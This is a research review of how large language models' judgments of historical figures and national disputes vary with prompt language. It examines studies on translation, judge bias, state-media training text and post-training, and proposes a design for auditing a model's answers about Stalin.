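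Answers in the different languages agreed almost perfectly on a statement that held the regime of Ion Antonescu, who ruled Romania as an ally of Nazi Germany, responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. Another statement said that Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist leader from 1965 to 1989, made "irrefutable" early contributions to the population's welfare. On that statement, the Russian answers' agreement with the overall majority fell to 0.15, where 1 is full agreement.

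A score of 0.15 corresponds to two of the 13 models siding with the majority. Chance alone is unlikely to make the other 11 all depart from it. But the score does not show whether the Russian answers were kinder to Ceaușescu or harsher. Cocu and colleagues call the majority a "consensus", meaning the most common answer across models and languages, not agreement among historians.

The Ceaușescu statement is loaded, because a model could accept that living standards rose in his first years and still reject the word "irrefutable". If the Russian translation used a weaker or stronger word, that could explain why 11 models changed together. Cocu and colleagues instead attribute the gap to training data, which would also fit this pattern, but they did not examine that data.

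The two statements also differ in kind, since the one about Antonescu is about who was responsible for a crime and the one about Ceaușescu is about how good his policies were. Answers might have differed between languages if the models had been asked whether Antonescu was a patriot, and they might have agreed on whether Ceaușescu's secret police persecuted dissidents. The type of question could therefore explain the contrast just as well as the strength of the evidence.

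Answers also differed by language on older national stories. Hungarian answers had an agreement score of only 0.38 on whether Transylvania, which passed from Hungary to Romania after the First World War, had a mostly Romanian population in 1918. Romanian and Hungarian answers differed especially on a statement about Michael the Brave, a prince who briefly united three principalities in 1600. It claimed that he did so to unite all Romanians, which attributes a modern national goal to him.

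### The same sentence with a different name

A model's attitude to a person can also show when nobody asks for it. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) took 450 sentences about people from European news, split equally between positive, neutral and negative. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into every sentence, in six languages, and asked seven models whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative about that person. The right answer depends only on the sentence, so if a model's answer changes with the name, its associations with that name have affected the answer.

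Stalin's average was −0.34 and Hitler's −0.81, where −1 would mean that the models read every sentence as negative. Hitler's score implies that the models read most of the neutral and positive sentences about him as negative too. John F. Kennedy was among the highest scorers at +0.13. Stalin's score is one of the few published figures for him, but it isn't broken down by language, so it can't show whether the models read sentences about him less negatively in Russian.

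Elbouanani and colleagues compare how models treat broad political camps in six languages. In all six, the models rated sentences about far-right politicians more negatively and sentences about left-wing politicians more positively. The difference was larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The models may have weaker political associations in those last three languages, or they may just interpret the sentences less accurately and make more random mistakes, which would pull the politicians' average scores closer together.

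The researchers compared a small and a large version of the Chinese model Qwen and found that the larger one's answers were more alike across languages. They also report that GPT-4o-mini had the same political leaning in English and Chinese. That claim needs checking because their appendix gives identical test results for the two languages, to the fourth decimal place in every cell, which looks like a copying error.

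### Disputes between nations

If models absorb national viewpoints from texts in each language, the prompt language should matter most when two countries give opposite accounts of an issue. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, none about a historical figure. They asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer. They also used machine translation to ask seven of the models the questions in the languages of the countries concerned.

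Seven issues involved countries with different languages. With seven models, that made 49 cases, and the model's stance reversed between the two languages in 18 of them (36.7%). For example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claim to disputed Aegean islands in Greek and Türkiye's claim in Turkish. Across all the models, translation changed 30 stances, slightly more than the 27 that changed after an opposing argument. The comparison is uneven because translation covered fewer issues but had two chances to change the stance on each two-language dispute.

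Testing a third language helps to show whether a shift comes from using Mandarin or from using any language other than English. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all 11 models moved towards China's side on US–China tensions when the language changed from English to Mandarin. In Portuguese, the language of neither party, the average shift was about a seventh as large. Most of the Mandarin effect therefore seems specific to Mandarin. The leader study had no such control, so it is unclear whether Gemini's leniency in Mandarin would also appear in Portuguese.

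Conflict between two nations doesn't always produce a language effect, however. All seven models in the study by Alali and colleagues answered that Ukraine was the justified side in the war that began in 2022, whether asked in Ukrainian or in Russian. But one of the Russian prompts was faulty. The example in the paper omits the word "justified" and asks roughly which side "came forward" in the conflict.

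No prompting method changed any model's answer that Palestinians are oppressed, or that the 2017 blockade of Qatar by four Arab states was unjustified. The Qatar result is weak evidence about prompt language, since both sides speak Arabic and the researchers had only one translation to test. DeepSeek also took the Chinese government's position on Tibet and the South China Sea under every method. Apparently, a developer's choices or training data can fix an answer so firmly that changing the prompt language doesn't change it.

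### A well-documented crime that still divides nations

The Antonescu result suggests that models agree across languages when guilt is well documented. A small East Asian study, *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025), provides a harder test. Kim and Kim used Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English to ask five models about four disputes. One concerned the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery before and during the Second World War. Survivors' testimony and other evidence document the system extensively, yet Korea and Japan still dispute how far the Japanese state was responsible and what it owes the victims.

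Kim and Kim asked about each dispute in four formats: an open question, a question to the model in the role of a historian or similar expert, a true-or-false statement, and a choice between two countries. They tested five models, so each dispute has 20 answers per language. They published every answer, and counting those on the comfort women gives the following totals.

| Prompt language | Favoured Korea's position | Favoured Japan's position | Neutral, unusable or other |
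|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Chinese | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Korean | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Japanese | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Kim and Kim conclude that Japanese prompts rarely produced answers on Japan's side. That is true of the Dokdo islets, which South Korea controls and Japan claims. Asked about them in Japanese, the models favoured Korea in nine answers and Japan in two. But on the comfort women, Japanese was the only language in which answers favouring Japan outnumbered those favouring Korea.

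The numbers are small, and each model answered each question only once. Three of the seven answers favouring Japan came from a single model, Rakuten 7B, which its developer trained for Japanese. The question format also affected the answers. Llama 3 favoured Japan on the true-or-false statement in all four languages, but favoured Korea in all four when it answered as an expert or chose between the countries. All five models are old and four are small, so current ones may behave differently. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that good documentation alone keeps answers the same across languages.

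Kim and Kim conclude more broadly that the prompt language dominates on factual questions, while the model's origin matters more on disputes. The first finding is weaker than it sounds, because the 70 factual questions were about "your country", for instance its name or dialling code. A model that answers "Korea" in Korean and "Japan" in Japanese is guessing where the user lives, not changing its answer about any fact. The second finding rests mainly on the Korean model Bllossom, which usually favoured Korea in disputes involving Korea, even when the question was in another language.

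These experiments only partly support the idea that language affects answers more where national narratives conflict than where guilt is well documented. The results on the Aegean islands and the Antonescu statement fit this idea. Those on the comfort women and the war in Ukraine fit less easily, because in both cases the evidence of wrongdoing is strong and the national accounts still conflict, yet the answers changed with the language in only one of them. The balance of texts from outside the two countries may explain the difference. If texts in most languages support one side, a model may give that side's account even when asked in the other side's language. None of these studies measured that balance.

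Archives document the executions of 1937 and 1938 under Stalin in detail, but national accounts of his rule still conflict. A fair test would ask the same models to judge matched statements about him in Russian, Ukrainian and English. One statement could be that he approved lists of people to be shot, and another that he deserves the main credit for the victory of 1945. If the models' answers matched across languages on the first statement but differed on the second, the difference would lie in how the models interpret his rule, since the man, the models and the question format would be the same.

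## Tests that found little effect, and errors that can look like one

Some studies that looked for a language effect on political or historical judgments reported almost none. If they are right, most questions about history get much the same answer in any language, and reversals like the one over the Aegean islands are exceptions.

### Rival accounts of the Cold War

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues collected 109 events from disputes between the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, including the Korean War and the Greek Civil War. They gave four models a neutral description of each event and two unlabelled accounts of it, one from each country's viewpoint. Each model had to choose one account, reject both or call them equally correct.

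The researchers then translated the prompts into Russian, French and Chinese with Google Translate, and reported "only marginal differences" from the English results. Telling GPT-4o-mini to answer as a Chinese patriot had far more effect. The model chose the American account of US–Chinese events in 81% of its English answers, but in only 5% when given that instruction.

The detailed results are less uniform than that summary. The table combines the four models and shows how often they chose the Soviet account.

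| Events | English | Russian | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Soviet–American events | 18% | 29% | 20% | 10% |
| 29 Soviet–Chinese events | 22% | 34% | 30% | 15% |

On both sets of events, each of the four models chose the Soviet account more often in Russian than in English. This pattern is consistent with a language effect, but Chinese prompts produced nearly the same result on the Soviet–Chinese events.

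Another possible explanation is that the option calling both accounts equally correct sounded more reasonable in translation. On the Soviet–American events, the share of answers choosing it rose from 22% in English to 53% in French. A French national viewpoint is an unlikely reason, since France was not one of the countries in these disputes. Salnikov and colleagues say they checked the translations, but if French wording could change that many answers, Russian wording could account for the smaller Russian shift.

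*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, from July 2026, gives better evidence of stability. Four models scored the power of the state and of civil society in twelve countries, decade by decade, on a scale from 0 to 10 with a written definition for each band of scores. For five of the countries, the models also did this in a local language, such as Chinese for China and Persian for Iran. Changing the language typically moved the models' average position for a country by 0.3 to 0.5 points, which is small compared with the differences between models. Scores also rose and fell in largely the same decades. Two runs in English would differ a little too, so part of this shift may be chance.

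*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) also found little effect. The researchers asked models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The models' overall political stance did not differ significantly between English and any other language. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which they supported more in German, Spanish and Italian. However, the researchers had first dropped nine of 15 models because their answers changed too much with the wording of a question, and those nine may also have been the most sensitive to language.

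### Why these results differ from the positive ones

These tests leave less for the language to influence than a request such as "Tell me about Stalin," where the model must choose the facts, the causes and the standard of judgment. Salnikov and colleagues supplied both accounts in the prompt, so the models did not have to recall facts or decide which to include. The July 2026 study supplied the standard in a rubric that defines what a 3 or a 7 means.

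Judging an event or a state is also different from judging a person. A model can accept the Soviet account of the Berlin Crisis without praising the Soviet leader, and it can give the Chinese state of the 1960s a high score for power without praising Mao. Similar answers to such questions across languages are therefore weak evidence about how a model judges either man.

The language in which a model reasons may also matter. The models in the July 2026 study often reasoned in English whatever the language of the prompt. They may have drawn on the same English-language knowledge each time, which could explain the similar scores. The study therefore treats its shifts as a lower bound on sensitivity to language. But an ordinary chatbot may also reason in English before it answers a Russian user, in which case the small effect would be realistic. None of these studies compared the same model reasoning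 in English and in the user's language.

Machine translation can't be the whole explanation, because Alali and colleagues also used it and the models' stances still reversed in more than a third of their two-language cases.

Averaging across models can also hide effects. The July 2026 study averaged four models, so opposite shifts in two of them would partly cancel out. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found statistically significant differences in only seven of 48 comparisons between languages in the Swiss test, and all seven came from two of the eight models, Llama and Mistral.

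### A political questionnaire in three languages

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, October 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the method. The researchers gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire about markets, authority and social norms, in English, Spanish and French. Each model answered it four times per language. The questionnaire places respondents on an economic axis from left (−10) to right (10) and a social axis from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (10).

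GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 on the economic axis in English and −0.9 in French, almost five points further right. Its successor GPT-5.2 moved 1.7 points to the left, and Qwen-2.5 hardly moved. French therefore did not shift the models in a consistent direction. Switching from English to Spanish or French also reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, though some of those pairs were nearly tied.

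The researchers then replaced the questionnaire's official Spanish and French versions with new machine translations, and 12 of the 13 most dependable shifts remained. Rewording the statements within each language had a bigger effect, removing GPT-3.5's two-point move to the right in Spanish and producing leftward moves in models that had barely shifted before. A different political questionnaire also produced differences between languages, but not the same ones. The finding that language matters was more robust than any estimate of the size or direction of its effect.

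The pattern changed again when the researchers told the models to answer as a supporter of one of five Argentine political currents, such as Peronism or libertarianism. Qwen, which had no dependable shift between languages under neutral instructions, had shifts under four of the five identities, while Mistral's dependable shifts disappeared. Answers to a neutral question about Stalin may therefore be a poor guide to how a model's answers differ between languages when a user first mentions being a communist or asks for a Ukrainian nationalist's view.

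### Chance variation between runs

The simplest error is to mistake ordinary variation, such as Cocu and colleagues found between identical runs, for a language effect.

Suppose a model rates Stalin on a scale from 1 to 5, with invented averages of 2.2 in Russian and 1.6 in English. The standard deviation, which measures how much the ratings vary from run to run, is 0.5 in both languages. The standard error shows how far the gap between the two averages would typically stray by chance. With five runs per language, it is:

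√(0.5²/5 + 0.5²/5) ≈ 0.32

The gap of 0.6 is 1.9 times this standard error. If language made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in nearly one experiment in ten. With 20 runs per language, the standard error falls to 0.16 and the same gap is 3.8 standard errors, which would occur by chance in fewer than one experiment in a thousand.

Two mistakes can invalidate this calculation. The first is to compare many figures and then pick out those with the largest gaps. This proves little, because a researcher who compares 40 figures should expect about two gaps of more than two standard errors even if language has no effect. The second is to turn off the randomness in a model's answers and count the replies as separate observations. The replies will be almost the same every time, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out.

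### Translations that are not equivalent

More runs can't correct a bad translation. If the Russian question uses a warmer word for "leader" than the English one, 1,000 runs will estimate the difference between the answers precisely, but that difference will still include the effect of the word.

Small changes of wording can shift a model's answers as much as a change of language. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the English questionnaire by translating it into German and back, the scores of four of the five models shifted by between 0.9 and 2.5 points on the economic axis, compared with an average difference of 0.8 between Spanish and English in their main test. They ran the reworded version in a separate session, so wording may not explain the whole change. Still, a study with one translation per language can't separate the effect of language from the effect of wording.

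*Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with Asian opinion surveys, checked its translations by having several people work on overlapping sets of questions and measuring how well they agreed. It also translated some questions back into English to look for changes in meaning. Back-translation catches gross errors but can miss differences in tone. For example, the neutral Russian *lider* and the reverential *vozhd* may both come back as "leader".

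Huang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by writing their question templates separately in each language. Native readers then reviewed the English, Chinese, German and Japanese material. Writing two versions of a question about Stalin this way in each language would show whether a gap between languages depends on one choice of words.

### Scales used differently across languages

Even with perfect translations, a model may use the answer options differently in each language. Huang and colleagues found that all eight models they tested leaned towards "no" on plain yes-or-no questions in every language, but how strongly they leaned depended on the combination of model and language.

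They corrected for this by asking each question in both directions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Was Stalin a good leader?" in 30% of its English replies and "no" to "Was Stalin a bad leader?" in 50%. The average favourable rate is 40%. If both figures are 40% in Russian, the underlying judgment is the same in both languages. An audit that asked only the first question would report a ten-point difference that comes entirely from the model's tendency to say "no" more often in English.

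Rating scales have similar problems. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' survey answers changed greatly when the researchers reversed the order of the options or altered the response format without changing the meaning.

A language can also raise ratings for everyone, as Mandarin did with Gemini's ratings of leaders. Audits can detect such a shift by including uncontested figures, about whom people in all the language communities largely agree. If those figures score 0.4 higher in Russian than in English, only part of the gap in the invented example is specific to Stalin:

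0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

The remaining 0.2 is much harder to establish than the original gap. With 20 runs per language, it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, even if the 0.4 is exactly right. Reaching two standard errors would take about 50 runs per language, and more in practice, because the 0.4 is also an estimate.

Comparing Stalin only with universally admired people who already score 5 in English would miss a general rise in Russian scores, because theirs can't go any higher. The uncontested figures should also include people whom nearly everyone condemns, such as Hitler, and some with scores close to Stalin's.

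Changing the prompt language may spread a model's scores further apart instead of raising them all equally. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models, in each of four languages, to estimate how acceptable people in each of four societies find everyday behaviour. Prompts in languages other than English sometimes made the societies look more different, but the extra differences matched survey data better in only two of the four models. A wider gap between Stalin and other leaders in Russian could likewise mean that the model spreads its scores more widely in Russian, not that it has different information about him or judges him differently.

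### A model judge that scores languages differently

When a model scores open answers, it may introduce a difference that the answers don't contain.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested model judges on questions and answers that professional translators had put into 22 languages besides English. The content was the same in every language, yet the average scores from four judges differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points across languages on a five-point scale. Scores were highest in Hindi and Hebrew and near the lowest in Italian, French and Spanish. In a test of two other judges, the range was at least 0.55 points, and English was always among the three lowest-scoring languages. Judges generally gave higher scores in languages with less training text.

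These judges rated the quality of answers, not how favourable they were to a person. Still, a bias of that size could alone produce most of the invented 0.6-point gap for Stalin. Scores that are not averages may be no more reliable. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, also gave judges parallel texts, and a later review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), puts the average agreement between languages at about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

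Comparisons within one language are safer. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, judges often picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, even in languages where their absolute scores were too high. An audit could therefore have a judge decide whether a Russian description of Stalin is more favourable than a Russian description of another leader, and do the same in English. It could then compare Stalin's rank among the same leaders across languages without assuming that a score of 3 means the same in both.

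Asking a model judge narrow questions also helps. Huang and colleagues asked theirs only which of two opposite claims, if either, a sentence supported. Two other model judges and native readers in four languages agreed with it on more than 95% of the replies they checked.

### Designing a sound audit

An audit of Stalin could ask each model the same questions in Russian, Ukrainian, English and Portuguese. Portuguese would be the neutral control, as it was in the test on US–China tensions. The audit would also cover 19 other figures, most of them uncontested and spread across the scale.

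Native speakers would write two versions of each question in every language, and each version would ask whether the person was a good leader and, separately, whether he was a bad one. Running each of these four questions 25 times would give 100 answers per figure and language, or 8,000 per model. The standard error for Stalin's gap would fall to 0.07, small enough to detect a difference of 0.2. The researchers should still report the two versions separately, because a gap that appears in only one probably comes from the wording.

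The same models should also write open descriptions, since a forced choice can't show which facts an answer leaves out. Native speakers would check a sample of the scoring in every language, and the judge would score a set of professionally translated texts to reveal any bias of its own. Refusals and answers for which the model visibly reasoned in another language should each be counted separately.

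Before collecting answers, the researchers should publish which figures and comparisons they will test, as Eriksson and colleagues did for their main findings. They should record the exact model versions and report each model's results separately. In the July 2026 study, about 1,600 requests cost roughly $15, so 8,000 answers would cost about $75 per model. Most of the budget would go to the native speakers who write the questions and check the scores.

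## Experiments on where the difference comes from

An audit can show that a model judges Stalin differently in Russian and English, but not why. One main explanation is that the training text in each language contains its own national account of such figures, and a model draws mostly on text in the language of the question. The other is that post-training gives the model preferences, which the prompt language then strengthens or weakens.

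Comparing finished chatbots can't show where the difference comes from because, as Buyl and colleagues point out, a developer's home region affects the training text, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules all at once. Experiments that change only the text or only the post-training give better evidence.

### National accounts in the training text

The first explanation requires training texts to differ between languages, and researchers can check this for Wikipedia, which developers often use as training data. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, compared articles on 2,542 battles in 20 language editions. They translated everything into English and scored the verbs for the power they imply, with "defeated" implying power and "survived" implying weakness. The Russian, Japanese and Hebrew editions portrayed their own side as more powerful than the enemy,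 while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions portrayed theirs as weaker. Editions gave very similar accounts of wars that didn't involve their own communities.

Much of this pattern reflects who won the battles. The Japanese edition's side won 61% of its battles, while the Arabic edition's side won 31%, and an accurate account of a defeat will contain verbs of weakness. But the Russian and Japanese editions still stood out after the researchers allowed for the outcome of each battle. The Russian articles also mentioned awards unusually often because they tend to record soldiers' medals. Choosing to include medals makes an account more heroic but not false.

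Evidence on biographies is thinner. Xia and Gomez-Zara cite a 2011 study by Callahan and Herring, which found that English and Polish articles about famous people differed in how much they stressed personal details and national identity. *Interactions of cultures and top people of Wikipedia* (2014) reports that each of 24 editions favours historical figures born where its language is spoken. Neither result is about how editions judge rulers. But *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions* (2017), which covers 193 countries in 30 editions, finds that the editions mostly agree on which periods of a country's history matter.

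Governments can influence such texts too. Ruwiki, launched in 2023, is a copy of Russian Wikipedia edited to comply with Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with the originals. Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75% of them, but those articles attract about 14% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. About 44% of the changes concerned occupied territory, sanctions or the wording used for the war in Ukraine. Soviet history was not among the main topics, although a tenth of the changes fit no category. Ruwiki's founder has announced plans to use it to train language models.

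State media are a larger source. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched a large collection of web pages that developers use to train models. State outlets' own websites supplied 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese pages, but 7.8% of the Belarusian and 17.8% of the Uyghur. These figures include editorially independent state outlets, which supplied about 40% of the state media pages in both Belarusian and Uyghur.

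Counting websites misses text that other sites copy. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, instead looked for long overlaps in wording with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found such overlaps in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of another widely used collection. Only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites. Overlaps were more common in documents that named a political leader or institution, at 3.3% to 24% depending on the name. Mao was one of the names searched, so the rate for documents that mention him was at least twice the average.

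### Adding text in one language

Waight and colleagues tested whether state media in the training text changes a model's answers, since its presence alone doesn't show that it does. They trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose original training text included very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 extra Chinese documents. One copy received news articles scripted by the government, another received other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and a third received ordinary web pages that did not match either state source. Every copy then went through the same post-training in English.

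The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o compare the answers with the original model's. For the copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o judged the new answer more favourable to the government in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on all 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

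Because the post-training was identical, the added text must have caused the difference. Ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, though less so than scripted news, which suggests that the national account in Chinese text comes only partly from propaganda. The size of the effect is weak evidence of what happens in commercial models, because Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text and the new documents came last in its training, when they probably have the most influence.

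Commercial models show the pattern this experiment predicts. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. They read both answers in one language, after translation, and did not know which language each was originally in. For questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the country 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

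Waight and colleagues then tested 37 countries that each have a dominant language and are home to at least 70% of its speakers. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models were to its government in the local language compared with English. The researchers later repeated the test with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and report the same pattern in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Russia was not among the 37. The questions were also about present governments, so the results would be a guide to answers about Stalin only where today's state media promote a particular view of him.

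### Why facts may stay within one language

The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, but Waight and colleagues found that they also changed the Llama copies' answers in other languages, including English. Among the other languages tested, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. These three share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Mao's surname, for instance, is the same character in both Chinese scripts and in Japanese.

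This fits the mixture of shared and language-specific features that researchers have found inside models. Suppose a model learns from a Russian text that Stalin signed a particular order. To use that fact in English, it has to connect "Stalin" with the Russian spelling "Сталин", retrieve the fact, which it may have stored mainly in association with Russian words, and express it in English. If any of these steps fails, the model can state the fact in Russian but omit it in English.

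Waight and colleagues cite several studies that support parts of this account. One found that some regions of a model's parameters serve particular language families. Another found that models tend to give the same factual answers in two languages when the languages' vocabularies overlap. A third found that models partly work through English internally, which may be one reason many answers barely change with the language.

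Nobody seems to have tested whether Russian accounts of Stalin influence models' Ukrainian answers about him more than their English ones. They might, because Russian and Ukrainian share much of their vocabulary and their spellings of his name differ by one letter. The influence might be especially likely because models have far less Ukrainian text to learn from.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

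*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested the second explanation directly by comparing the base and post-trained versions of seven open models, each from a different developer. Three developers were Western (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu).

The models read invented incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. Eight countries gave 28 possible pairs. Bladon and Bent swapped the order and the roles of the countries, and kept the 31 of their 79 scenarios in which the models usually answered the two opposite questions consistently. They ran everything in English, French and Chinese.

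Instead of counting answers, they read off the probability that a model assigned to each country and expressed the preference in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and −1 means the same odds against it. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen scored −0.15, or 0.86 to 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The post-trained version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1.

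Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction their developers' home countries would suggest. All three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The exception, 01.AI's Yi, moved slightly away. A split at least this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

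The next table shows how far the scores moved towards China (+) or away from it (−) when the language changed from English to Chinese.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Yi (01.AI) | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| Llama (Meta) | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma (Google) | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| GLM (Zhipu) | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Baichuan | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | +0.13 | −0.99 |

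The difference between the columns could easily be due to chance. The shifts towards China aren't consistently larger in the right-hand column, though they should be if Chinese prompts generally amplified what post-training had instilled. Without Mistral, the average shift is smaller after post-training (+0.16) than before it (+0.28).

But all seven base models moved towards China in Chinese, as the first explanation predicts. The shifts are mostly small, and the translation may have contributed to them. Bladon and Bent had Claude translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and that style could itself have cued the state's viewpoint.

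### Mistral and France

The clearest example of a preference that depends on the prompt language comes from the French developer Mistral. Its post-trained model's score for favourability to France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, a change from odds of about 4 to 1 against France to about 1.6 to 1 in its favour.

Bladon and Bent describe this as the only case in which a post-trained model favoured France, but their own table gives positive scores in French for every model except Qwen, and Google's Gemma scores higher than Mistral. Mistral is unusual for the size of the change.

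That change is also hard to trust. The Mistral model gave the two permitted answers, A and B, a combined probability of only 9% in English, compared with 60% in French. In English it would nearly always have begun its reply with something else, so the comparison is between a small, possibly unrepresentative part of its English behaviour and most of its French behaviour. The base version gave A and B a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score is almost meaningless.

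### How far the result reaches

The claim that base models are neutral needs qualification. Bladon and Bent excluded GLM's base model because it behaved unlike the others and may already have been trained on assistant-style data. The remaining six ranged from −0.15 to −0.73, where −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. The researchers also acknowledge that a base model might have a preference that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal.

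Even Qwen's preference was less visible in ordinary writing. When Bladon and Bent let it give a sentence or two of reasons first, its score fell to +0.84 and it chose China in only about half of its answers. All the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least. Invented countries have no history, so some of the preference depends on national identity rather than on any account of events.

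Bladon and Bent can't tell which part of post-training caused the change, or whether the developers intended it. The change could be a side effect of training for helpfulness or caution. It could also reflect legal requirements, since *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content.

### Both causes can operate

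The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Waight and colleagues varied the training text and kept the post-training the same, while Bladon and Bent compared the same models before and after post-training. Answers changed in both cases, so each cause can have an effect on its own. The two may also work together, since a base model could learn a national account from its training text but express it only after post-training has taught it to answer questions. This is compatible with the results of Waight and colleagues, who tested their models only after post-training.

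An experiment that varied both the training texts and the post-training would show how much each contributes. Researchers could train copies of one base model on additional Russian or English texts about Stalin, give each copy one of two kinds of post-training, and question all of them in both languages. Bladon and Bent suggest the simpler step of testing open models whose developers publish copies from every stage of training.

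Training text probably matters more for historical figures than Bladon and Bent's title implies. Their scenarios supply all the facts, so the test mainly detects a preference for one country, but national accounts of Stalin also differ in which facts they include and whom they blame. No experiment has yet measured how much each of the two causes affects judgments of a named ruler.

### Planted websites or missing sources

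Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so a country's account of its history can reach users without being in the training text. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers to questions about those claims. NewsGuard suggested that the network was "grooming" models by publishing large amounts of text online for them to pick up.

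*LLMs grooming or data voids*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, disputes this. Working from Britain and Switzerland, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, for not publishing all of them, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

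All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones that closely matched Pravda's own stories, and none came in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. For example, if almost no other sites have written about an alleged laboratory in Armenia, a chatbot may cite the Pravda sites.

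The evidence supports the study's main point that such answers are rare on well-covered topics. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to publish on topics that lack reliable sources. The study also asked questions only in English, and a topic covered well in English may have very little coverage in Belarusian or Uyghur.

A single deportation or a minor official might be a data void in a major language, but Stalin's rule as a whole is not one in any of them. Such gaps could grow. Li and colleagues found that the number of English pages from editorially independent state-funded outlets fell several-fold in late 2024, apparently because publishers had blocked the programs that collect web text. Pages from state-controlled outlets fell much less.

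### Remedies and how they have performed

If the text is the main cause, developers could add independent histories in each language, remove state-scripted material or have the chatbot consult sources from several countries. Li and colleagues tested the third option on 251 disputed territories. They asked four older models, in the claimants' languages, which country each territory belonged to, after giving them state media either from all the claimants or only from the country associated with the prompt language.

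Every model gave more similar answers across languages after reading all sides, but the English answers agreed less often with Wikipedia, the researchers' standard of accuracy. Giving the models Wikipedia articles instead improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, though this result is partly circular because Wikipedia was also the standard. A chatbot that consulted Russian and Ukrainian state media on Stalin might also become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

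The evidence on training text shows only how to make the problem worse. Waight and colleagues showed that adding scripted news shifts a model's answers, but they didn't test whether adding independent accounts would shift them back. They also cite work suggesting that it is hard to remove a particular influence after training without damaging the model. One article proposes two remedies for data voids: more reliable reporting on neglected topics, and warnings when a search finds few good sources. It didn't test either remedy.

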